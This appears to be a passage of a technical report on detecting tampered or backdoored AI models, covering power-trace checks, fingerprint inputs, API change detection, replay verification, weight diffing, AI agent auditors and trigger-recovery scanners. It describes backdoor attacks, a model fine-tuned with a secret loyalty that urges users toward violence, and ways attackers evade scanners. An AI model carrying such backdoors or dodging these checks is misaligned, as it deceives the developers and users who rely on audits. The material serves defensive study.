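A separate device can also check a model without access to its weights by measuring the power the processor draws, which varies slightly with the numbers it handles. Paul and Zuzak designed one such method, Michscan, for customers who license a small model but cannot inspect it. They tested Michscan on a microcontroller, the kind of simple processor found in sensors and medical devices.

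Before deployment, the customer runs the model 500 times on the same input and records its power consumption each time. They choose one recording as a template and calculate how closely each of the others correlates with it, which shows how much the recordings vary when the model is unaltered. To check the model later, they run the same input a few more times and correlate the new recordings with the template. The Mann-Whitney U test ranks the old and new correlations together and estimates how likely the new ones would be if the model had not changed. Michscan raises an alarm if that probability is below a chosen threshold.

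Paul and Zuzak tested Michscan on four small models that recognised spoken words, images or handwritten digits. For each model, they prepared 100 copies with a backdoor added by retraining, 100 with the final layer fine-tuned on wrong labels, and 100 with four parameters altered in the final layer. With five runs per check, Michscan correctly classified all 1,200 altered cases and all 400 clean cases. In another test, on the digit model, it detected all 100 cases in which a single bit had changed.

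With three runs per check, however, the results were much worse:

| Case | Correct with three runs | Correct with five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from retraining | 282 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong labels | 219 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Four altered parameters | 67 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Clean model | 195 of 400 | 400 of 400 |

In the last row, the test used three runs and raised a false alarm in about half of the clean cases. Paul and Zuzak set the threshold at 10⁻⁵, so a valid test should raise a false alarm about once in 100,000 checks, however many runs it uses. They attribute the poor results to the small sample, since the test requires at least five runs. But a small sample should mainly make a valid test miss changes, not raise more false alarms, so the test's assumptions may not hold for these measurements. Repeating the experiment would be worthwhile before relying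 on the perfect scores.

Zero false alarms in 400 clean cases is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.75%. At one check a minute, a 0.75% rate would mean about 11 false alarms a day. Michscan also can't distinguish tampering from a failing component or a change in the device's surroundings, so someone has to investigate each alarm.

The customer needs a new template for each device and after every approved update. An attacker who controls the device's software might recognise the fixed test input and switch to a clean copy of the model for the check, if the device has room to store one.

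Nobody has shown that checking weights through power measurements would work on a data-centre GPU, where many requests run at once and power use varies for many other reasons. Cloud customers can't take these measurements unless the provider gives them access to detailed power sensors, so for now they have to judge the model from its outputs.

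## Detecting altered weights from a model's outputs

Someone who can't read a model's weights can still send it inputs and look at the answers. Customers of an AI service are in this position, and so is a developer whose model runs on another company's machines. They can't rely on a hash of the weights from the operator, who could have calculated it from an unaltered copy. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposed testing the model's answers to a few inputs that are unusually sensitive to changes in the weights.

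### Deriving a fingerprint input

Let f(W, x) be the output of a model with weights W on input x. If someone changes the weights by a small amount ΔW, the output changes by approximately

(∂f/∂W) · ΔW.

To estimate how a small change in the weights affects the output, the tester multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to each weight by the change in that weight, then adds the results. The tester doesn't know which weights an attacker will change, so He and colleagues choose the input that maximizes the sum of the squared derivatives, called a *fingerprint input*. The tester stores the approved model's answer to this input and later compares it with the service's answer.

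In the classifier with weights (2, −1, 0), the derivative of the score with respect to the third weight is x₃. This is why the test cases with x₃ = 0 did not detect the edit and the input (1, 1, 1) did.

Testing a single input can still miss some changes to the weights. At (1, 1, 1), adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the score unchanged. If the service returned exact scores, three suitable inputs would be enough to determine all three weights, but no practical number of queries could do this for billions of weights.

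A service that returns only "yes" or "no" reveals less. If the third weight changes to −0.1, the score at (1, 1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.9 and the answer is still "yes". But the input (1, 1.95, 1) scores 0.05 before the change and −0.05 after it, so the answer changes to "no". Inputs near the *decision boundary*, where the model switches from one answer to another, can reveal much smaller changes.

### Tests on image classifiers

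He and colleagues started with ordinary photographs and adjusted the pixels to increase the sum of squared derivatives, while keeping each picture close to the original. When a neuron outputs zero for a picture, small changes to the weights on its outgoing connections don't affect the answer, just as when x₃ = 0. The researchers therefore made 100 candidate pictures and selected a few that together activated as many neurons as possible.

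They counted a change as detected if the model's top answer differed for at least one picture:

| Change to the model | 1 picture | 2 pictures | 5 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as various other signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% or more |
| Weights compressed from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

Testing with two ordinary pictures detected the stop-sign change only 10.6% of the time. Detection also improved when the compressed model returned its top three answers instead of one, and a single picture was then enough every time.

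These results may not hold for edits like Lazarus. He et al. calculated the derivatives only for the final layer because, they said, every existing attack changed it. In one example, their ten chosen pictures left nearly a fifth of the 4,096 neurons inactive, and the Lazarus attack targets neurons that are inactive on ordinary input.

*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes ways to find inputs near a model's decision boundaries. One method slightly alters an ordinary picture until the model's answer flips, which puts the picture just past the boundary. Another makes small random changes to the weights and keeps the pictures whose answers change. A third uses images of random black-and-white pixels and requires no knowledge of the model.

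If each input has a probability p of revealing a change, and the inputs are independent, the chance that at least one of s inputs reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)^s.

If each input has probability p of revealing the alteration, the tester needs 7 inputs for a 99% chance of detecting it when p is 0.5, but 459 when p is 0.01. In a test on a backdoored digit classifier, the answers changed for about 5% of ordinary pictures and 46% of random ones. At those rates, a tester would detect the backdoor about 42% of the time with ten ordinary pictures and 99.8% of the time with ten random ones.

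A *fragile watermark* is a set of particular answers to secret inputs that the developer trains into the model in a way that later changes to the weights easily disturb. It is useful because it doesn't survive fine-tuning, unlike watermarks for proving ownership, which have to. The developer usually has to change the model to add a fragile watermark, and then evaluate and sign the changed version, whereas fingerprint inputs work on a finished model.

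### Why an unaltered service gives different answers

Le Merrer and Trédan, and He and colleagues, both say their methods raise no false alarms. This assumes that an unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same input, which is rarely true of language model services.

The most obvious reason is sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, called a *logit*, and the service picks a token at random with probability proportional to e^(z/T). The *temperature* T controls how random the choice is. As T approaches 0, the service nearly always picks the token with the highest logit.

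A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs at that setting. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can affect the order in which the GPU adds numbers. As in training, that order affects rounding. Different GPUs and software also affect it. A rounding difference can change one token, which can then alter the rest of the answer. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their parts, other users' requests can also influence which parts a token goes through. Engineers can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware by using routines whose results don't depend on the batch.

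Other differences are deliberate. A provider may quantize the weights, add a default system prompt or discourage repetition, and customers may not know. Whether this counts as tampering depends on what the developer approved. Karvonen and colleagues had to decide which deviations to accept when one standard software library ran a Qwen model with deviations as large as those from rounding some stored values to 8 bits. They judged these too large to treat as normal and left the library out of their main baseline.

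Legitimate updates also change a model's answers, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an update from an attack. A developer knows when it has approved an update and can then calculate new reference answers. It should calculate them from the signed file on a separate machine, because answers recorded from the updated service would reflect any tampering that happened during the update.

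### Tracking token probabilities

Since the answers vary, a tester has to compare distributions instead of single answers. Some services make this easier by returning the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They average each token's log probability over the requests and compare the averages from two periods. To judge whether the difference could be chance, they shuffle the requests between the two periods many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original one.

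To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or removing weights. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the test gave the altered one the higher score 91.5% of the time. An earlier test that compares whole answers did so 67.0% of the time, and a set of algebra questions 87.8%. The new test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It did worse with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, because one LoRA step moved the weights of one small model about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

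At GPT-4.1 prices, running the new test every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the earlier test. But only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these said it makes changes regularly. The test therefore appears to find real changes, but without confirmation nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate on live services. Nothing suggests that any of the 37 was an attack.

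### Inputs on the border between two tokens

For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, adapted the idea of testing near a boundary. They look for *border inputs*, for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. If d is the difference between the two logits, and no other token is close, the probability of the first token is

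1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

In an exact tie, d is 0 and each token has a 50% chance. At a temperature of 0.01, a change in the weights that raises d to 0.05 increases the first token's probability to 99.3%. If d had started at 2, the same change would have made no visible difference. At a tie, the derivative of the probability with respect to d is 1/(4T), which grows without limit as T approaches 0.

A tester can find border inputs without knowing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues send random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keep the ones that give more than one answer. For most of the production services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They report that the method is about as accurate as tests that use log probabilities and costs a thirtieth as much as other text-only tests. An earlier method, ESF, builds sensitive inputs from a language model's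 internals, so it suits a developer better than a customer.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Every test that compares noisy outputs needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose that a test's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the model is unaltered and on 2 after a particular change. With four times as many queries, random variation halves relative to the change, so the two curves are four standard deviations apart instead of two. The choice of threshold then has these effects:

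| False alarms per check | Changes missed | Changes missed with four times the queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 18% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, hourly checks would produce about 88 false alarms a year on one service, or about 45 a day across 189 services. This helps explain why Chauvin and colleagues, when they monitored live services, reported a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. A rule that strict will miss small changes that the same test could detect in the laboratory.

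More queries reduce random variation, but they can't remove a lasting difference between two legitimate configurations. If a provider moves an unaltered model to new hardware and its outputs shift slightly, a test with enough queries will detect the shift every time. The tester can raise the detection threshold to ignore the shift, but the test will then also miss tampering that changes the outputs by the same amount.

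### Testing whether a service runs the claimed model

A customer with a copy of an open-weight model can compare a service's answers with the copy's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test in which the customer gets one answer from the service and typically 100 from the local copy for each prompt, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by how likely its tokens are under the local copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. The test covers harmful fine-tuning and quantization as well as full substitution, but Karvonen and colleagues note that it can't reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

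A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The test uses a local copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer is. It then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which absorbs much of the effect of the provider's settings, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. To set the threshold, the researchers simulated honest services with 16 to 19 different configurations and used the highest threshold that any of them needed.

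The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. When the researchers calibrated two older tests, including their own adaptation of Zhu and colleagues' test, to tolerate the same honest configurations, neither detected any substitutions when a tenth of the answers came from a substitute.

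These tests would help detect the swap of a whole model, but they are poor at detecting small edits. If even an earlier release can pass as the current one, a model with seven altered neurons probably can too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that log probabilities, where a service returns them, give stronger guarantees than tests on text alone.

### Replaying answers on a trusted copy

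A developer can also check individual answers from its serving machines. It feeds the prompt and the answer into a trusted copy of the model on a separate machine, then compares the copy's calculations at each token with what the serving machine produced. This takes less machine time than generating the answer again, because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

*TOPLOC* (2025) has the serving machine save a compressed record of the largest values in the model's last hidden layer, using 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The verifier recalculates these values and checks that they are close enough to the record. The paper reports that this detected every unauthorized change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this, saying that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses minor deviations such as quantization. They also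 point out that a matching record shows only that the approved model would calculate those values for that text, not that it wrote the text.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks how the service chose each token. Many services add a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. If the verifier uses the same random seed, it adds the same numbers, and over 98% of its tokens match the service's. When the tokens differ, the verifier compares their totals in its own copy of the model. For example, if its preferred token totals 5.2 and the service's token totals 5.1, rounding could explain the mismatch. If the service's token totals only 2.1, something else is probably wrong.

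Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that some stored values had been rounded to 8 bits. A second version, which compares compressed internal values as TOPLOC does, needed two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. Small changes were easier to detect when the service and the verifier used the same hardware. With mixed hardware, the main version of Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one mixture-of-experts model.

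The verifier needs the weights, so customers can use these methods only for open-weight models. To check normal sampled answers with Token-DiFR, customers must also be able to set the random seed, which the provider has to allow. A developer has the weights and can set the seed for its own model, and it could have people who don't operate the serving machines run the verifier.

### Changes that appear only with a trigger

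Like ordinary test cases, fingerprint inputs can't detect an edit that leaves the model's answers to them unchanged. For example, when Le Merrer and Trédan set the smallest weights in a digit classifier to zero, its accuracy on 10,000 test pictures stayed at exactly 98.49%. The tester also has to keep the test inputs secret, since an attacker who knows them can make the altered model still give the expected answers.

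A backdoor usually changes ordinary outputs slightly, and that change could still reveal it. The best Lazarus edit to Nemotron had an average divergence of 0.0022. A standard approximation suggests that a tester who knew exactly how the edit changed the probabilities would need about 5,000 tokens to limit both false alarms and misses to 1%. A real tester doesn't know this and would need more, and hardware differences could hide the effect altogether. Sensitive inputs might reduce the number of tokens needed, but the experiments on log probabilities covered fine-tuning, noise and removed weights, not edits to a few dormant neurons.

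Replaying real conversations is more likely to catch a backdoor in use. If the trigger appears and the altered model writes a malicious command, an unaltered copy will probably assign that text a very low probability. If the backdoor fires in 100 conversations, a developer that replays a random 1% of all conversations has a 63% chance of checking at least one of those 100. The developer would have to look at the most suspicious tokens in each conversation, because a short command would hardly affect an average over thousands of tokens.

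Replay can't detect a backdoor introduced by tampering with the training run, because the trusted copy has the same backdoor and its output will match the malicious command.

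## Searching for tampering without a trusted original

Most of the checks described so far compare a model with something trusted, such as a hash, a recorded run or an approved copy's answers. Sometimes nobody has such a reference. A company may download a model that its publisher never signed, or a developer may learn that an intruder had access to a training run from its first step, which makes every checkpoint suspect.

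An investigator without a trusted original may still have the *base model*, the model that someone fine-tuned to make the suspect one. They can then subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and study what changed. If they don't have the base model, they have to judge the suspect model alone, which is much harder.

### Comparing a model with its base

Fine-tuning normally changes nearly every weight a little, while an edit like Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with 1,000 weights each, and fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.001. The change to each neuron then has a length of √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, and the change to the whole layer has a length of 1. An edit that moves only seven neurons, by 0.38 each, also changes the layer by about 1 (√7 × 0.38), but each edited neuron moves about twelve times as far as a neuron in the fine-tuned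 layer. The seven neurons would still stand out if someone fine-tuned the edited model afterwards.

Zeng and colleagues advise model hubs and vendors to compare every model with its stated base model. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after each update. The method also works on quantized models, since rounding changes each weight only slightly.

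A concentrated change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering. Researchers have developed ways to correct individual facts in a model by editing the weights of a single layer, and a developer might do this openly.

A backdoor installed by fine-tuning is harder to find this way, because it changes the weights as widely as legitimate fine-tuning does. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses the direction of the changes instead of their size. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights, then monitors the running model for inputs that strongly activate them. In tests on backdoored language models, it detected every use of the backdoor, with few false alarms. However, it raises an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to approving one for release.

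Comparison can't reveal tampering in the base itself. If the backdoor was already there, subtracting the base removes it from view.

### AI agents as auditors

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that AI agents can spot unusual changes to weights if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights. The error rates in the Lazarus paper come from audits without the original, so they don't show how much having it would have helped.

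For these audits, Zeng and colleagues used 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with a two-hour limit and no information about the attack, the trigger or where to look. The agents could examine the weights and run the model. They then had to call it tampered, clean or undetermined:

| Auditor | Models | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
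|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits than Opus 5.5, but it never called any model clean, so it couldn't be used to clear a model for release. Opus 5.5 cleared nearly all the unedited models, but also 41% of the edited ones.

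An earlier trial shows how easily such an audit can go wrong. One session of Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron model and recovered part of the payload. But its instructions had given a neuron's location as an example, and that neuron happened to be one of the seven. A second session with the same instructions examined the unedited model and wrongly reported tampering because it misread an *attention sink*, a harmless quirk in which a model gives a few tokens far more attention than their meaning justifies.

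The team also built a detector that needs less computation, partly from patterns that an AI agent suggested. Each neuron in the layer that Lazarus edits has two sets of weights that determine when it activates and a third that determines what it adds to the output. The detector measures how large these sets are compared with other neurons' and whether they point in suspicious directions, such as straight towards one particular token. It uses five such measurements to estimate the probability that someone edited the model. On models held back for testing, it caught 32 of 35 edited ones and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. With so few unedited models, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

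The detection rate probably overstates how well the detector would do against a new attack. All 114 edited models are variants of three base models, and most differ only in a few settings of the edit. Zeng and colleagues split them at random into training and test sets, so the detector was trained on close variants of nearly every edited model in the test set. They acknowledge that they tested it only on this family of edits.

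Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam raised a related objection, telling ITPro that Microsoft's article about the research gave no operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The paper does give rates, but only for this small collection. Kirkwood also said that catching experimental edits "does not establish reliable detection against an attacker designing around the scanner", which applies to the paper too. If the scanner is public, an attacker can run it on several versions of an edit and use one that passes.

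The time an audit takes would also matter on a large hub. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and auditing each of them once, at two hours per model, would take an agent over four million hours. A developer with a few dozen release candidates could easily audit them all.

### Recovering a trigger from a poisoned model

Microsoft researchers took a different approach to backdoors that come from poisoned training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files and tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, especially poisoned ones. It works in four steps:

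1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A poisoned model often writes out entire poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts short sequences from the recurring text in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs that the model is treating one of them as a trigger. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
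4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, it reports a backdoor.

The third step uses three signs. The first is a change in *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the one a language model is processing. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the rest of the question attended little to them. The second sign is a fall in *entropy*, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed answer lowers entropy in this way. The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes very unlikely.

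The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that responded to a trigger with a fixed phrase, and 5 of the 6 that responded by writing insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 21% (at 95% confidence).

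The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers. They also focused on fixed triggers, but an attacker could use one that depends on context.

The scanner's search doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does, but its final step depends on the behaviour. It uses one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, the two behaviours in the tests, and would need other scores to find other behaviours. In the five fixed-phrase models the scanner missed, the suspicion score was close to zero, so it didn't distinguish them from clean models.

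It would probably not find a Lazarus edit, because the attacker doesn't train the model on poisoned examples that it could memorise. A small independent experiment suggests that other published methods may have similar trouble. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports that candidate triggers generated by a published method revealed nothing unusual. A *linear probe*, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal values, scored harmless made-up strings about as highly as real triggers. Comparison with the base model worked better. This is one blog post about a few models, but its results are consistent with Papailiopoulos's view that reliable detection depends on having the original.

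### Six years of competitions

The US intelligence research agency IARPA began work on this problem in 2020 with its TrojAI programme, before large language models were common. NIST ran a public leaderboard on which teams competed to identify models with backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe two main methods in the programme's final report.

*Weight analysis* checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when teams had comparable models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from normal variation. The Lazarus detector is a partial exception, because it checks a single layer for traces of one known attack.

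*Trigger inversion* searches for an input that produces suspicious behaviour. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful method in the competitions, especially as the models grew. For an image classifier, a program can search for a trigger by gradually adjusting the pixels along the gradient. Text can't be adjusted gradually, and a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Testing them all at a million a second would take a billion years. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of this search by getting the model to reveal likely candidates.

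Methods that worked for images needed major changes to work for text. The report calls the older methods obsolete for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed string.

Finding a trigger doesn't prove tampering. Models can develop triggers by themselves, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that unintentional failures in a pipeline can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. A developer would want to fix the fault in either case, but would only need to search for an insider if it was deliberate.

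### Audits for secret loyalties

Backdoors with a fixed trigger and response are the easiest to define and test for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied something closer to the secret loyalties that worry Banerjee and Aarne. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician, the model's *principal*. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

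The models did this in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, but in at most 1% when the researchers substituted a different politician. On ordinary conversations, the average KL divergence from the original model was at most 0.0043, about as small as in the Lazarus edits.

The researchers then played the part of auditors who could talk to the model but not see its weights. They questioned it directly, started its answers for it, and had it write both sides of a conversation, among other techniques. They also used Petri, an automated auditing agent. They varied how much the auditor knew, with these results for the three models:

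| What the auditor knew | Success rate of each manual technique |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| Which politician it favours | 0% to 17% |

Each technique had 30 attempts per model, so a result of 0% is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. Petri's conversations didn't reveal the loyalty either until the auditor knew which politician the model was loyal to.

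Detection was difficult even when Petri's instructions included both the politician and the circumstances. Petri elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but it got similar answers in 70% of its conversations with the smallest untrained model. An auditor without the untrained model for comparison could easily have concluded that a clean model had been tampered with.

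An auditor could try many combinations of politicians and circumstances. Testing 1,000 politicians in 100 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take two million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless the auditor can narrow down the candidates.

The audits used only the models' outputs, and methods that examine internal values may do better. The loyalty was also unusually narrow, which made it hard to find but less useful to an attacker, since it often failed to appear even when Petri created conditions that should have triggered it.

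Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger used another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven received the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three received the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned, which would still be enough to start an investigation. Data that hides its purpose, as in the Phantom Transfer experiments, could escape this check. The check also requires the training data, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

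### The argument that inspection can't replace provenance

Better scanners might solve some of these problems, but a mathematical result limits what any scanner can do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

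They call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, which excludes methods such as trying every possible key. They prove two main results, each showing that a backdoor can evade a different kind of inspection.

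An attacker can tamper with any classifier by adding a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered and original classifiers give different answers, even if it can query both. This limit applies only to *black-box* inspection, in which the inspector sees the classifier's answers but not its weights. Someone who reads the weights might notice the extra component.

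The other result holds against *white-box* inspection, in which the inspector has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model called random Fourier features. The trainer draws many random vectors g and random numbers b, and for each pair the model computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where x is the input and g·x is the sum of the products of their entries. Training only determines how much each of these values counts towards the score.

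An honest trainer draws each g from a normal distribution. A dishonest one picks a secret vector s and draws vectors that look normally distributed, except that g·s is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then shifts every g·x by about half a cycle. Because cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), this changes the sign of every value and therefore of the score, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

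The argument from this construction to provenance goes as follows:

1. Inspectors can do only a feasible amount of computation.
2. No feasible computation can distinguish the dishonest vectors from normal ones without knowing s. This is an assumption, but it follows from the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much modern cryptography also relies.
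3. The dishonest trainer does everything else honestly. A test that could distinguish the finished models could therefore be used to distinguish the vectors, which contradicts the second premise.
4. So any feasible inspection flags backdoored and clean models of this type at almost exactly the same rate.
5. Confidence that such a model has no backdoor must therefore come from evidence about how the trainer made it.

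The proof covers the first four steps, and the fifth is a practical conclusion. A dishonest trainer's signature wouldn't count as such evidence, but a verified training record would if someone else had chosen the random seed, because the trainer then couldn't pick special vectors. Choi and colleagues proposed a similar commitment to a seed for other reasons.

### Replies to the argument

The white-box proof covers only special kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier features, and prove a similar result for a simple network whose first layer is random. In both, training doesn't change the weights that hide the backdoor. Training a language model changes the weights in every layer, so the proof doesn't show that a backdoor could be hidden in one. In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box result to more general networks, provided that the attacker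 first *obfuscates* them, rewriting them so that nobody can work out how they function. Known obfuscation methods with strong guarantees are far too slow for a large model. An obfuscated model would also look unusual, though its owner could say that it was protecting trade secrets.

Scanning can still be useful despite the theorem, which shows that some backdoors can escape every feasible scanner, but not that most attackers will build such backdoors. The agents that audited Lazarus edits found most of the edits.

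A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan developed this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Suppose a model is meant to double any number, and does so except on a few secret triggers. To double 3, the user picks a random number such as 10, enters 13 and 10 separately, and subtracts the second answer from the first (26 − 20 = 6). Even if 3 is a trigger, the user never enters it, so it can't activate the backdoor. The attacker can't predict which numbers the user will enter, so a few triggers will almost never affect the result.

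This works because a simple rule connects the correct answers. The paper's guarantees cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or have another suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows a rule for combining the answers to two random requests into a correct computer program.

Removing a backdoor is much less certain for large models. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since the methods that teams tried in TrojAI reduced the threat but could leave some of it behind. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments by Evan Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, one of which made them harder to detect. If a developer has an untampered checkpoint, going back to it is safer than trying to repair the model.

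### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good scanner gives mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that one model in 10,000 has been tampered with. Among a million models, the scanner flags 90 of the 100 tampered ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, are correct.

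The Lazarus detector's false-alarm rate was nearly ten times higher. At the rates in its test, only about one in 1,060 alarms would be correct.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching a larger share of the tampered models. If a scanner caught all 100 tampered models but its false-alarm rate stayed the same, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 90 and flagged 0.01% of clean models, about 47% would be correct. But to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a tester would have to scan about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. The published tests used between 13 and 103 clean models.

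A second scanner with the same error rates could recheck the flagged models. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 45% of the models that both flagged would have been tampered with. But the same harmless oddity, such as an attention sink, may cause both to raise a false alarm. Comparing flagged models with their base models is a better second check because it uses different evidence.

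The calculation changes considerably when there is already reason to suspect tampering. Suppose a developer learns that an intruder had write access to its registry and estimates a 10% chance that the intruder altered a particular model. A scanner that catches 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would raise that chance to about 91% if it flagged the model, and lower it to about 1% if it found nothing. Even 1% may be too high for a model that runs commands on the company's servers.
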